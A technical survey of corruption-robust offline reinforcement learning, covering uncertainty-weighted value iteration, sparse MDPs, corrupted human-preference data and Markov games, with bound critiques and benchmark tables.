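The weighted coverage coefficient CC^σ is n times the largest per-step average of b²/σ² along the optimal policy's path. Its size depends on the weights as well as on the quality of the log.

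To remove the weights, Ye and colleagues assume a well-explored dataset. For any two functions in the class, the average squared difference over the log must be at least C times the square of their largest difference anywhere. Then CC^σ is at most 1/C. For linear functions, this requires the smallest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix to be of order 1/d, the highest order possible, and the bound becomes

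$$\mathrm{SubOpt}\;\lesssim\;\frac{Hd^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{d\zeta}{n}.$$

The corruption term dζ/n matches the lower bound, so corruption of order √n adds no more error than sampling noise does on clean data. However, the sampling term is so large that, with d = 50, H = 10 and constants set to 1, it falls below the highest possible return of 1 only after 12.5 million episodes.

According to the abstract, the result holds under single-policy coverage, meaning that the log needs to cover only the optimal policy. The linear bound doesn't support this. If the workshop log had no records of servicing a good machine, which the best policy never does, κ would still be 5, but the smallest eigenvalue would be 0 and 1/C would be infinite. In the conference version, Ye and colleagues state the corruption term as ζ√(CC/C)/n, where CC is a coverage coefficient without weights. This term combines single-policy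 and uniform coverage, and it is also infinite in this example.

Under the well-explored assumption, the weights are not even necessary. Let D be the largest difference between the fitted function and the result of the true Bellman operator. The assumption makes the left side of the first inequality at least nCD², and the corruption sum is at most 2ζD because no difference exceeds D. Up to constants, this gives

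$$nCD^2\lesssim\ln N+\zeta D\quad\Rightarrow\quad D\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{nC}}+\frac{\zeta}{nC}.$$

Adding these errors over the horizon gives H√(ln N/(nC)) + ζ/(nC), the same bound as Theorem 1 for well-explored data. Ordinary least squares achieves this without weights, a bonus or knowledge of ζ. Similarly, in the proof by Ye and colleagues, every weight on a well-explored log equals 1 until ζ exceeds H√(nC ln N), the point where the corruption term overtakes the sampling term.

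Ye and colleagues compare their corruption term, dζ/n, with the d√(ζ/n) in Zhang and colleagues' earlier theorem for partial coverage. With d = 50 and ζ = n/10,000, these terms are 0.005 and 0.5. Under uniform coverage, however, Zhang and colleagues' bound is also linear in the corruption level.

The weights do help when coverage is partial. In the tabular case, CC^σ is the average of n/m along the optimal policy's path, which is at most dκ. The corruption term in the first bound of Theorem 1 is then dκζ/n, which is linear in ζ and depends only on what the optimal policy visits. The claim of single-policy coverage therefore holds for tables.

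With general features, the weights can increase the coefficient. Suppose ten records have feature vectors of length 1 in the same direction, the optimal policy needs only vectors a tenth as long in that direction, and α is 0.1. The weights set σ² to 10 for all ten records, which makes the optimal policy's coefficient in that direction ten times as large as without weights. Neither version of the paper bounds CC^σ by single-policy coverage alone.

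### Weighting a likelihood

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* applies the same idea to learning transition probabilities instead of values. Its offline algorithm, Corruption-Robust Pessimistic MLE (CR-PMLE), divides the log-likelihood of each recorded next state by an uncertainty weight. It measures disagreement between two models by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It then keeps the models whose weighted likelihood is close to the best and picks the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest.

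Likelihoods are harder to protect from corruption than squared errors. If a model assigns a next state near-zero probability, one false record showing that state can change the model's log-likelihood by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof therefore assumes that the probabilities under any candidate model and the true one differ by at most a factor of B, and log B appears in the bound. It also assumes known rewards. The adversary cannot produce next states that are impossible in the clean process, so the analysis does not cover a workshop record in which a serviced machine ends up worn. However, the method does not need Bellman completeness.

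The coverage coefficient in the main bound again includes the weights, and the paper states that removing them requires a stronger coverage condition. The algorithm searches a whole class of models, and the paper leaves practical versions to future work.

### When the total is unknown

CR-PEVI uses the total corruption ζ to set both α and the radius. Setting ζ too high loosens the bound and setting it too low can invalidate the bound, as with ε in the bonus of Zhang and colleagues.

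Some results for online learning don't require knowing the total corruption. He and colleagues prove a regret of order d√K + dC when the learner knows C, the total corruption over K rounds. Previous methods for general contextual bandits were either inefficient or had looser bounds, such as d√K + dC√K. When C is unknown, the learner can set α as if C were √K. The regret is then of order d√K as long as C does not exceed √K, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. Above that level, it can grow in proportion to K. They also prove that any algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data has this weakness. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends the weights to general function classes, with regret that depends additively on ζ. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* proves a similar trade-off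 for its online algorithm, but only remarks that tuning α gives a similar result for its offline one.

Ye and colleagues suggest setting α to order 1/√n offline, by analogy with the online results. This assumes total corruption of order √n, which a log with a fixed share of false records eventually exceeds. They give no offline proof for this choice, and Zhang and colleagues' two-bandit example shows that any such proof would have to assume good coverage.

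The adversary in Theorem 1 alters only rewards and next states. This restriction is essential because the weights and the bonus both measure how well the logged features support an estimate. If an adversary could also forge states and actions, a cluster of fake records would make a direction look well covered and would receive full weight.

### Ensembles as a substitute for the bonus

Neural networks have no fixed feature map, so there is no matrix Λ to invert. Deep methods often train several Q-networks from different random starting points instead and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. The networks tend to agree where the log contains many records and differ elsewhere. Ye and colleagues justify the substitution with a calculation for linear functions. If the noise is normal with variance 1, the standard deviation of the estimate φᵀŵ across fits is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which equals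 the linear bonus.

Three methods of this kind serve as baselines in their experiments. SAC-N, a variant of the actor-critic method SAC, trains N Q-networks and computes a shared target from their lowest estimate. EDAC adds a loss term that makes the networks respond differently to changes in the action, so it needs fewer networks. Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), from *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022), gives each network its own target. Its policy maximizes the mean of the networks' estimates minus β times their standard deviation.

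Corruption weakens the link between the networks' disagreement and their error. They all train on the same log, so a false record pulls them in the same direction. They can then agree closely on a wrong value, and subtracting their standard deviation corrects little.

### UWMSG and its test

Uncertainty Weighted MSG (UWMSG) is the neural version of CR-PEVI. It keeps MSG's policy objective and divides each network's squared error by σ(s, a)², where

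$$\sigma(s,a)=\mathrm{clip}\big(\mu\cdot\mathrm{std}_k\,Q_k(s,a),\;1,\;10\big).$$

The standard deviation is taken across ten networks, and the user tunes μ. Clipping keeps σ between 1 and 10, so a record's weight can fall no lower than 1/100. Ye and colleagues compute the weights from the current networks instead of solving for them iteratively.

The formula above also departs from the theory by dividing the loss by the square of the uncertainty, whereas CR-PEVI divides it by a number proportional to the uncertainty. The paper's main text describes CR-PEVI's rule for UWMSG, but the implementation details give the squared version. The threshold of 1 also has no fixed meaning, because the simulators' rewards are not on the theory's scale, so whether a standard deviation of 5 is large depends on the task.

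The older Uncertainty-Weighted Actor-Critic (UWAC) also divides the loss by an uncertainty. It uses the uncertainty at the next state and the policy's next action to reduce the influence of actions missing from the log, whereas UWMSG uses the uncertainty at the recorded state and action. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) reduces the loss on records with high uncertainty, as measured by entropy.

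Ye and colleagues tested UWMSG on the medium dataset for Halfcheetah and the medium-replay datasets for Walker2d and Hopper. Four attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the records. The random reward attack, for example, replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. Each method trained for 3 million updates with 10 random seeds. The table gives average returns, with standard deviations across seeds for UWMSG and MSG.

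| Task and attack | UWMSG | MSG | EDAC | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, random reward | 7,300 ± 169 | 4,340 ± 3,959 | 7,128 | 7,358 |
| Halfcheetah, random dynamics | 1,425 ± 1,660 | 213 ± 793 | −12 | −66 |
| Halfcheetah, adversarial reward | 1,017 ± 504 | 243 ± 339 | −127 | −56 |
| Halfcheetah, adversarial dynamics | 4,144 ± 1,438 | −87 ± 1,056 | 374 | −247 |
| Walker2d, random reward | 2,190 ± 603 | 539 ± 535 | −4 | −4 |
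| Walker2d, random dynamics | 2,279 ± 706 | 2,123 ± 822 | −4 | −3 |
| Walker2d, adversarial reward | 1,433 ± 592 | 606 ± 311 | 61 | 10 |
| Walker2d, adversarial dynamics | 946 ± 300 | 506 ± 176 | −5 | −5 |
| Hopper, random reward | 2,021 ± 889 | 1,600 ± 815 | 108 | 179 |
| Hopper, random dynamics | 2,116 ± 619 | 1,553 ± 533 | 6 | 4 |
| Hopper, adversarial reward | 751 ± 73 | 651 ± 58 | 29 | 112 |
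| Hopper, adversarial dynamics | 931 ± 228 | 718 ± 204 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 2,212.8 | 1,083.6 | 630.0 | 607.1 |

UWMSG beats MSG in all twelve settings, and its average return is 104% higher. The improvement falls to 53% without Halfcheetah, where returns are much larger than in the other two tasks. Two Halfcheetah settings, random reward and adversarial dynamics, account for more than half of the total gain. SAC-N does slightly better than UWMSG under random rewards on Halfcheetah, but SAC-N and EDAC have returns near zero on Walker2d and Hopper. Other tests of ensemble methods on corrupted data show similar failures.

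Results vary widely between seeds. Under random dynamics on Halfcheetah, UWMSG's standard deviation exceeds its mean, so some runs learned a useful policy and others learned almost nothing. Under random dynamics on Walker2d, UWMSG leads MSG by 156, but the standard error of the difference is about 340, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

Tuning may also favor UWMSG. Ye and colleagues searched five values of μ for each combination of task and attack, while MSG has no such parameter. Picking the best-scoring of five equally good settings raises the expected average by about 1.2 standard errors. If they chose μ on the seeds they reported, the increase would be about 260 for the random dynamics attack on Walker2d, which is more than UWMSG's lead over MSG. Someone with only a corrupted log and no simulator would need another way to choose μ.

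Under Theorem 1, α shrinks as ζ grows, so μ should rise, but the tuned μ is lower at the larger ζ in these results. On Hopper, the chosen μ is 0.7 for an estimated ζ of 2.4 million and 1.0 for 20,000. On Walker2d, it is 0.3 at 2.7 million and 0.5 at 9,000. Ye and colleagues' estimates of ζ are rough, particularly for rewards, but the tuned values still don't support the relationship in the theorem.

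In a further experiment with five seeds, Ye and colleagues varied the share of altered records while keeping the size of the alterations fixed. UWMSG's returns fell as the share rose, and altering next states lowered returns more than altering rewards did, even when the estimated ζ was lower for the next-state alterations.

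## Sparse features, human preferences and several agents

The bounds in the previous sections assume more records than features, numerical rewards and a single decision-maker. Later papers drop these assumptions one at a time, and each change makes the error's dependence on ε worse, the running time longer, or both.

### Ten thousand warning lamps

Tran and colleagues study sparse linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions depend on only s of the d features and the learner does not know which. They aim for a bound in which d appears only inside a logarithm. For example, suppose a machine has 10,000 warning lamps, each of which lights up on about 1% of days, independently of the others, and only five of them help predict the day's profit. In a log of 5,000 days, each lamp is lit about 50 times, which is enough to estimate five weights but not 10,000.

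A natural start is a robust regression that allows at most s non-zero weights. Its estimate and the true weight vector each involve five lamps, so they differ on at most ten. The error for a given day is at most the regression's radius α times the inverse-covariance norm of that day's features, counting only those ten lamps. Each lit lamp adds about 1/0.01 = 100 to the squared norm. On nine days out of ten, none of the ten lamps is lit and the error is zero, so the norm averages only about 1 over all days.

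The learner cannot use this to shrink its pessimism bonus, because it doesn't know which ten lamps are involved. To exceed the error everywhere, the bonus has to be computed for the worst ten lamps on each day separately. About 100 lamps are lit on any day, so the worst ten are always lit, and the norm is about 30 every day. The bonus is thirty times larger than if the learner knew the ten lamps.

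Tran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a different example, in which the features are independent coin flips and the matrix in the norm is a small number λ times the identity. Choosing the worst 2s features at each point gives a squared norm of about 2s/λ, and any fixed choice gives s/λ. The difference is large when λ is small, but the ratio is only 2, so the example is weaker than it looks. Both examples show that the usual analysis of value iteration gives a poor bound on sparse problems, but neither proves that value iteration fails on them.

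### A critic that evaluates one policy at a time

Actor-critic methods alternate between two steps. A critic estimates the value of the current policy, and an actor then shifts that policy towards actions with higher estimates. The version by Tran and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that picks all actions equally often.
2. For the current policy π, let the critic find weight vectors w₁, …, w_H that solve

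$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_H}\ \sum_a \pi_1(a\mid x_1)\,\phi(x_1,a)^\top w_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w_h-\hat w_h\|_{\hat\Sigma_h}\le\alpha_h,\ \ \|w_h\|_0\le s,\ \ \|w_h\|_1\le H+1-h.$$

3. Add η times the critic's weights to the actor's parameters v, and let the new policy choose action a with probability proportional to exp(φᵀv).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 N times, and return a random mixture of all the policies.

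Here x₁ is the starting state, and ŵ_h is the robust regression estimate for the reward plus the next step's value under π and w_{h+1}. The critic searches all sparse weight vectors that fit the logged data and picks those that give the lowest value at x₁. With high probability the true weights of π are among the candidates, so this lowest value does not exceed the true one. The critic may still overestimate individual actions, but the proof needs pessimism only for the policy being evaluated and only at the starting state.

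At each step, the critic's weights differ from the correct ones on at most 2s features, and these features are the same for every state. In the lamp example, the ten lamps stay fixed while the days vary, so the average of 1 applies instead of 30. In general, the norm averages at most √(6κs) along the path of the comparison policy, where κ is the relative condition number restricted to sparse directions. The actor's gradual learning adds a term of order H²√(log A/N) for A actions.

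One step of the proof is incomplete because it applies a union bound to the N policies as if they were fixed in advance, but the actor computes each one from the same log that the critic uses. A full proof would need a regression bound that holds simultaneously for every policy the actor might produce.

### Three estimators and their price

The size of α depends on the regression routine. Tran and colleagues consider three, two of which come from work by Merad and Gaïffas on high-dimensional regression.

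| Estimator | Coverage needed | What it bounds | Corruption part of the bound | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares with a limit on the sum of absolute weights | uniform, ξ | sum of absolute weight errors | s√ε/ξ | yes |
| Search over all sets of s features and all ways to drop an ε fraction of records | none | average squared prediction error | ε | no |
| Same limit on absolute weights, without the coverage | none | average squared prediction error | √ε | yes |

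The exhaustive search is infeasible in practice. Choosing 5 features out of 10,000 and 20 records to drop out of 2,000 gives more than 10⁶⁵ combinations to try. Cleverer methods could skip some of them, but choosing the best subset of features is NP-hard in general.

The critic's radius α is proportional to the square root of the squared prediction error, so the suboptimality is of order H²√(κsε) for the exhaustive estimator and H²√(κs)·ε^(1/4) for the polynomial-time one. Tran and colleagues list √(sε) for both in their introduction, but their theorem for the polynomial-time estimator has the fourth root, which follows from taking the square root of √ε. With H = 10, κ = 1, s = 5 and constants set to 1, the corruption term stays below the maximum return of 10 until the corrupted fraction of trajectories reaches 2 in 1,000 for the exhaustive estimator and 4 in a million for the polynomial-time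 one.

The faster estimator does not make the whole algorithm fast, because the critic's problem still allows at most s non-zero weights. Tran and colleagues know of no polynomial-time way to solve this problem without further assumptions on the data. Dropping the limit would bring back a factor of √(κd).

The sampling term is also small only with a large dataset. It falls as N^(−1/4), and with the same numbers and logarithms set to 1, it drops below 10 only at about 1.25 million trajectories. However, this number hardly changes even if the number of features rises from ten thousand to ten million.

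Under uniform coverage, value iteration without a bonus also works in the sparse case. It runs in polynomial time, and its corruption term is of order H²s√ε/ξ. Converted to the same feature scale, the earlier bound of Zhang and colleagues is H²√d·ε/ξ, which is smaller when ε is below s²/d, or 0.25% in the lamp example. The sparse bound is better when corruption is above that level, or when N is too small to make the earlier bound's sampling term small. Tran and colleagues suspect that a better sparse regression routine would reduce the factor s√ε to √(sε), which would improve the dependence on s but not on ε.

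### Learning rewards from comparisons

Logs often contain no numerical rewards, only judgments about which of two episodes went better. Learning from such judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where an adversary alters an ε fraction of the compared pairs, changing the labels, the recorded episodes or both. It assumes that a judge prefers the first episode with probability σ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the total rewards of the first and second episodes and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

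Since an adversary may alter features as well as preference labels, the algorithm first removes pairs with unusual feature differences. It then estimates the reward weights θ by trimmed maximum likelihood, choosing the θ and the (1 − ε)N pairs that together give the highest likelihood. It alternates between keeping the pairs that the current θ explains best and refitting θ to them.

Suppose a judge compares the same two episodes 100 times, and the first is better by 2 units. The judge prefers the first in about 88 comparisons. If an adversary reverses ten of these labels, the count is 78 to 22, and ordinary maximum likelihood estimates a difference of ln(78/22) = 1.27. Trimming with ε = 0.1 drops ten of the minority labels and estimates ln(78/12) = 1.87. But if no labels were reversed, trimming still drops ten of the twelve genuine minority labels and estimates ln(88/2) = 3.78.

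Errors of this size are hard to avoid. A shift of ε in the share p of positive labels moves the estimated difference by roughly ε/(p(1 − p)), and p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the true difference grows. This is why the error bound for θ contains a factor exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))), where L is the greatest length of an episode's feature vector and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Because of the term with ε, the bound falls only almost in proportion to ε, which is written as ε^(1−o(1)). The summary of the result omits the constant factor exp(2L), which is about 560 for L = √10.

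Comparisons depend only on the difference between two episodes' features, so the data must cover these differences too. If both episodes in every pair contain exactly one service, we can't tell from the labels whether an episode with two services would be better. If the data uniformly cover both the features and their differences, the estimate θ̂ is close to the true θ. Running R-LSVI once, with φᵀθ̂ in place of the missing rewards, is then enough, and the loss is of order ε^(1−o(1)).

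### An offline learner as a subroutine

Without uniform coverage, many reward models fit the labels about equally well. Mandal and colleagues keep every model whose average log-likelihood is within a margin of the best fit. The margin grows in proportion to ε, and this confidence set contains the true θ with high probability. A pessimistic policy does well under the least favorable model in the set. Its performance is measured relative to a reference policy because the labels determine only differences in reward.

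To find the least favorable model, the algorithm minimizes V*(θ) − V^ref(θ) over the set, where V*(θ) is the best return achievable under the reward model θ and V^ref(θ) is the return of the reference policy. The return of a fixed policy is linear in θ, so V^ref is linear and V*, a maximum of linear functions, is convex. Their difference is therefore convex, and gradient descent can minimize it. Each evaluation of V* requires solving an offline learning problem on a corrupted log, and the algorithm uses the robust offline learner for this.

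R-LSVI returns a policy and an estimate of its value, but no gradient. The algorithm therefore moves θ by small random steps and measures how the estimated value changes. If each estimate is off by up to f and the step has size μ, the estimated slope is off by about f/μ. A larger step reduces this error but smooths the function more, which adds an error proportional to μ. The total error is smallest when μ is of order √f, and it is then also of order √f. Under partial coverage f is of order √ε, so the final loss is of order ε^(1/4). The number of calls to R-LSVI is of order H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³, which is polynomial but comes to about 10¹⁶ for H = 10, d = 50 and ε = 0.01.

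A gradient from the offline learner itself avoids the compromise. The slope of V* at θ is the average feature vector of the best policy for θ. Mandal and colleagues therefore construct a second robust learner, which solves the linear program behind the MDP and returns this vector along with the policy. The error f then enters directly, the loss is of order √ε, and the number of calls falls to order 1/(εν), where ν is a new measure of coverage called the generalized coverage ratio:

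$$\bar\phi^\top\,\Sigma^{-2}\,\bar\phi\;<\;\nu,$$

where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the comparison policy and Σ describes the data.

This condition differs from a finite κ, and either ν or κ can be much larger than the other. If a policy's features alternate between 1 and −1 in a direction that the data never cover, their average is 0 and ν can be finite, but κ is infinite. If there is only one feature and it equals 0.01 in every record and for the comparison policy, κ is 1 but ν is 10,000. The theorem with the √ε rate assumes both a finite ν for the features and a finite relative condition number for the feature differences, although only the first appears in the introduction's list of results.

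The last step of both algorithms looks doubtful. They average the reward models from all rounds and return a policy that is best for the average, but a policy that is best for the least favorable model need not have the best worst case. Suppose one policy is exactly as good as the reference under every model in the set, while a second is between 1 worse and 1 better than the reference, depending on the model. A pessimistic algorithm should select the first. If gradient descent starts from a model that favors the second policy, it stops once that policy's advantage reaches 0, and the average over all rounds still gives it a small advantage. The algorithm then returns the second policy, which may actually be 1 worse than the reference. The robust learner's own pessimism prevents this only if the second policy's features are also rare in the log. Returning a mixture of the policies from all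 rounds, as the sparse actor-critic does, would avoid the problem.

### Two players with opposite interests

In a Markov game, several players act at once and the next state depends on all their actions. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies the two-player zero-sum case, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The error of a learned pair is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone.

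Even in a clean log, covering the equilibrium is not enough to learn it. Consider a one-step game in which the row player picks top or bottom to maximize the payoff and the column player picks left or right to minimize it.

| Actions | In the log | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top, left | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| top, right | no | 1 | 0 |
| bottom, left | no | 0 | 1 |
| bottom, right | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

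The equilibrium is top and left in game 1 and bottom and right in game 2. The log covers both pairs and looks the same in both games, so the learner must play the same way in each. If it plays top with probability p and left with probability q, its loss is 1 − (p + q)/2 in game 1 and (p + q)/2 in game 2. These losses add up to 1, so the learner loses at least 0.5 in one of the games. The log must also cover every pair in which one player deviates from the equilibrium, a condition called unilateral coverage.

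The algorithm is a robust version of pessimistic value iteration for games. It keeps a low and a high estimate of every value. It finds the maximizing player's strategy by solving a matrix game with the low estimates, and the minimizing player's by solving one with the high estimates. Each matrix game can be solved as a linear program, so this part runs in polynomial time.

Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound of order Hdε and, under uniform coverage, an upper bound of H(H + γ)ε/ξ, where γ is the reward noise. An ordinary MDP is a game in which the second player has only one action, so the upper bound applies there too. It has one fewer factor of H than the bound in the original R-LSVI theorem, consistent with the tighter count described earlier, but it assumes that the data still have uniform coverage after corruption.

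Their results under weaker coverage are relevant to whether the √ε for single agents is necessary. If the adversary alters only rewards and next states, and the remaining log satisfies a linear version of unilateral coverage, the loss is linear in ε. If it can also alter states and actions, and only the clean data had the coverage, the rate becomes √ε. The loss is linear again if every feature vector has at least a fixed length. The bonus for this case uses the norm ‖Λ⁻¹φ‖, which Lykouris and colleagues had already used in another setting. The length condition excludes genuine features that are tiny compared with forged ones, which is when a few forged records can distort a regression most. Tabular problems satisfy it automatically. But the linear bound has a factor of d³ instead of d^(3/2), so with constants set to 1 it is smaller than the √ε bound only when ε is below 1/d³, or 8 in a million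 for d = 50.

### Many agents, each with its own preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) combines multi-agent games with preference data. Each of n agents labels every pair of episodes according to its own interests, and an adversary alters an ε fraction of the labeled pairs. The learner estimates one reward model per agent by trimmed maximum likelihood and computes optimistic and pessimistic values. It then looks for the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating.

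With uniform coverage, the gap is of order ε^(1−o(1)). The bound includes a factor of e^H, about 22,000 for H = 10, for the same reason as in the single-agent case. The algorithm also evaluates every joint policy. With 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, one agent alone has 3⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about 7 × 10²³.

Under unilateral coverage, the gap is of order √ε. The learner again needs the least favorable reward model in a confidence set, but the linear-programming approach of Mandal and colleagues has no counterpart for games. Nika and colleagues instead use gradient ascent on the gap of the equilibrium policy. They know neither the equilibrium nor the gradient, so they replace the gradient with a robust estimate of the difference between the average features of the two policies that collected the data.

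This substitute is crude because it is the same in every round and for every agent, while the true gradient depends on which deviation has the highest value under the current rewards. If the two data-collecting policies are identical, which the coverage condition allows, the substitute is zero and the ascent stays at its random starting point. The √ε rate may depend more on how small the confidence set is than on the search within it.

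Nika and colleagues settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium to make the computation feasible. In this kind of equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light that tells one driver to go and the other to wait. No agent gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal, though one might gain by disobeying after seeing it. Optimistic Hedge finds such an equilibrium at each state by having each agent repeatedly raise the probability of actions that have done well, with extra weight on the latest round. After T₂ rounds, this adds an error of only Hn²/T₂, so the √ε rate is unchanged.

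The running time is still not polynomial because it includes a term (nd)^(log(1/ε)), whose exponent grows as ε shrinks. The algorithm is therefore slowest when the data is nearly clean. With two agents, 50 features and constants set to 1, the term is about 10⁹ for ε = 0.01 and 10¹⁸ for ε = 0.0001. It does not grow with the number of gradient or Hedge rounds, so it probably comes from the robust reward estimate. If so, the single-agent method has a similar term in its running time, because it uses the same kind of estimate.

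Nika and colleagues leave open whether √ε is the best possible rate when coverage is not uniform, and they have not yet implemented their algorithms. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world.

The table shows only how the rates depend on ε. "Given subroutines" means that the algorithm runs in polynomial time if its robust regression and estimation routines do.

| Setting | Coverage | Rate in ε | Polynomial time |
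|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse MDP, value iteration or actor-critic | uniform | √ε | yes |
| Sparse MDP, actor-critic with exhaustive estimator | one policy, sparse directions | √ε | no |
| Sparse MDP, actor-critic with polynomial-time estimator | one policy, sparse directions | ε^(1/4) | no, because of the critic |
| Preferences, one agent | uniform | ε^(1−o(1)) | given subroutines |
| Preferences, one agent | finite relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | given subroutines |
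| Preferences, one agent | the same, plus finite generalized coverage ratio | √ε | given subroutines |
| Two-player zero-sum game | uniform | ε | given subroutines |
| Two-player zero-sum game | unilateral, on the clean data | √ε, or ε if no feature vector is too short | given subroutines |
| Preferences, n agents, Nash equilibrium | uniform | ε^(1−o(1)) | no |
| Preferences, n agents, Nash equilibrium | unilateral | √ε | no |
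| Preferences, n agents, coarse correlated equilibrium | unilateral | √ε | no, quasi-polynomial |

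## Implicit Q-learning on corrupted data

Yang and colleagues tested existing deep methods on corrupted logs. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) had the best average score in their main comparison, although it has no mechanism for handling corruption. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine designed it for clean data in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), to avoid estimating the value of actions that never occur in the log.

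### Three losses

Ordinary Q-learning fits Q(s, a) to the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, which may have no records and an inflated estimate. IQL instead takes the value of the next state from a separate function V(s), which it trains only on recorded actions. It minimizes three losses, each averaged over the log:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf 1(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\quad u=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$
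$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big],$$
$$L_\pi=-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The first loss makes V(s) an expectile of the recorded actions' Q-values. It weights squared errors by τ when Q lies above V and by 1 − τ when Q lies below. With τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean, and a larger τ moves it towards the maximum.

In the workshop log, 350 records show a worn machine running and 20 show it being serviced. On day 1, the Q-value is 0.4 for running and 0.6 for servicing. For τ = 0.7, the expectile V satisfies 0.7 × 20 × (0.6 − V) = 0.3 × 350 × (V − 0.4).

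| τ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V for a worn machine on day 1 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.468 | 0.570 |

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the highest Q-value among recorded actions, which is 0.6 here, as τ goes to 1. A large τ makes the optimization harder, so they set τ to 0.7 for the walking robots and 0.9 for mazes. When the best action is rare, as it is here, τ = 0.7 gives a value close to the mean.

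The second loss uses an ordinary squared error, so Q averages over next states. Running a good machine on day 1 gives a target of 1.0 if the machine stays good and 0.7 if it wears out. An expectile of these targets with τ = 0.7 would be 0.91 instead of the true mean of 0.85, because it would give extra weight to the higher target as if a better action, rather than luck, had produced it.

The third loss trains the policy to imitate the log, with more weight on actions that have a high Q-value. With τ = 0.7, the policy services a worn machine on day 1 with probability 9% for β = 3 and 96% for β = 30, compared with 5% in the log. Kostrikov and colleagues cap each weight at 100, so a false record with a huge estimated advantage counts at most a hundred times as much as one with zero estimated advantage.

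The policy has no effect on Q or V during training. A wrong Q-value can therefore change how strongly the policy imitates a recorded action, but it cannot train the policy to choose an action whose value is overestimated because the action is missing from the data.

### The test protocol

Yang and colleagues used the medium-replay datasets for Halfcheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. In the main experiments, they corrupted one element per run (state, action, reward or next state) in a random 30% of the records, with a corruption scale of 1. At this scale, the random attack on a state or action shifts each coordinate by up to one of its standard deviations in either direction. Random rewards lie between −30 and 30, because smaller ones did little harm.

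The adversarial attacks flip the sign of rewards and change other entries to minimize value functions trained on clean data. Yang and colleagues took these functions from an EDAC agent and ran 100 steps of gradient descent, limiting the change in each coordinate to one standard deviation.

Yang and colleagues trained each method for 3 million updates with four random seeds, keeping τ = 0.7 and β = 3 throughout. Their version of IQL outputs a single action for each state instead of the original's normal distribution over actions, which generally scored lower on corrupted data.

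The table gives normalized scores from the 2024 conference version. The single-element columns show averages over the three robots under random attacks. CQL trains its Q-function to give low values to actions outside the log. SQL, like IQL, learns only from recorded actions. Imitation copies the logged actions without using rewards.

| Method | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Average, random | Average, adversarial |
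|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 | 26.6 |
| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 25.8 |
| Imitation | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 13.7 |

IQL has the best average in the table under both kinds of attack, though it loses 31% of its clean score under random attacks and 46% under adversarial ones. But EDAC does better than IQL when only actions are corrupted, and CQL scores more than twice as high as IQL on Hopper under the adversarial state attack (78.0 against 32.8). The two ensemble methods, EDAC and MSG, lose more than 60% of their clean scores on average under random attacks.

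Decision Transformer, a sequence model that chooses actions from the episode's history, has higher average scores than IQL in a supplementary comparison, with 46.0 under random attacks and 42.7 under adversarial ones. It trains on whole trajectories, which contain each state only once, so state and next-state corruption are the same attack for it.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, reran IQL with three seeds, building on Yang and colleagues' published code. Under random state corruption, IQL scored 21.0, 24.7 and 58.4 on the three robots, close to the original 21.4, 27.2 and 52.0. Under adversarial state corruption, it scored 21.2 on Walker2d, compared with 37.7 originally, with a standard deviation of about 13 in both papers.

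### What each attack can and cannot do

Imitation lost only 0.4% of its clean score under random attacks. Half of the twelve settings corrupt only rewards or next states, which imitation ignores. Random noise on actions also does little damage, because the noise averages to zero and the policy learns an average of recorded actions. The adversarial attack pushes actions in harmful directions. Imitation's average score falls from 25.7 under random action corruption to 11.6 under the adversarial attack, and IQL's falls from 63.3 to 31.0.

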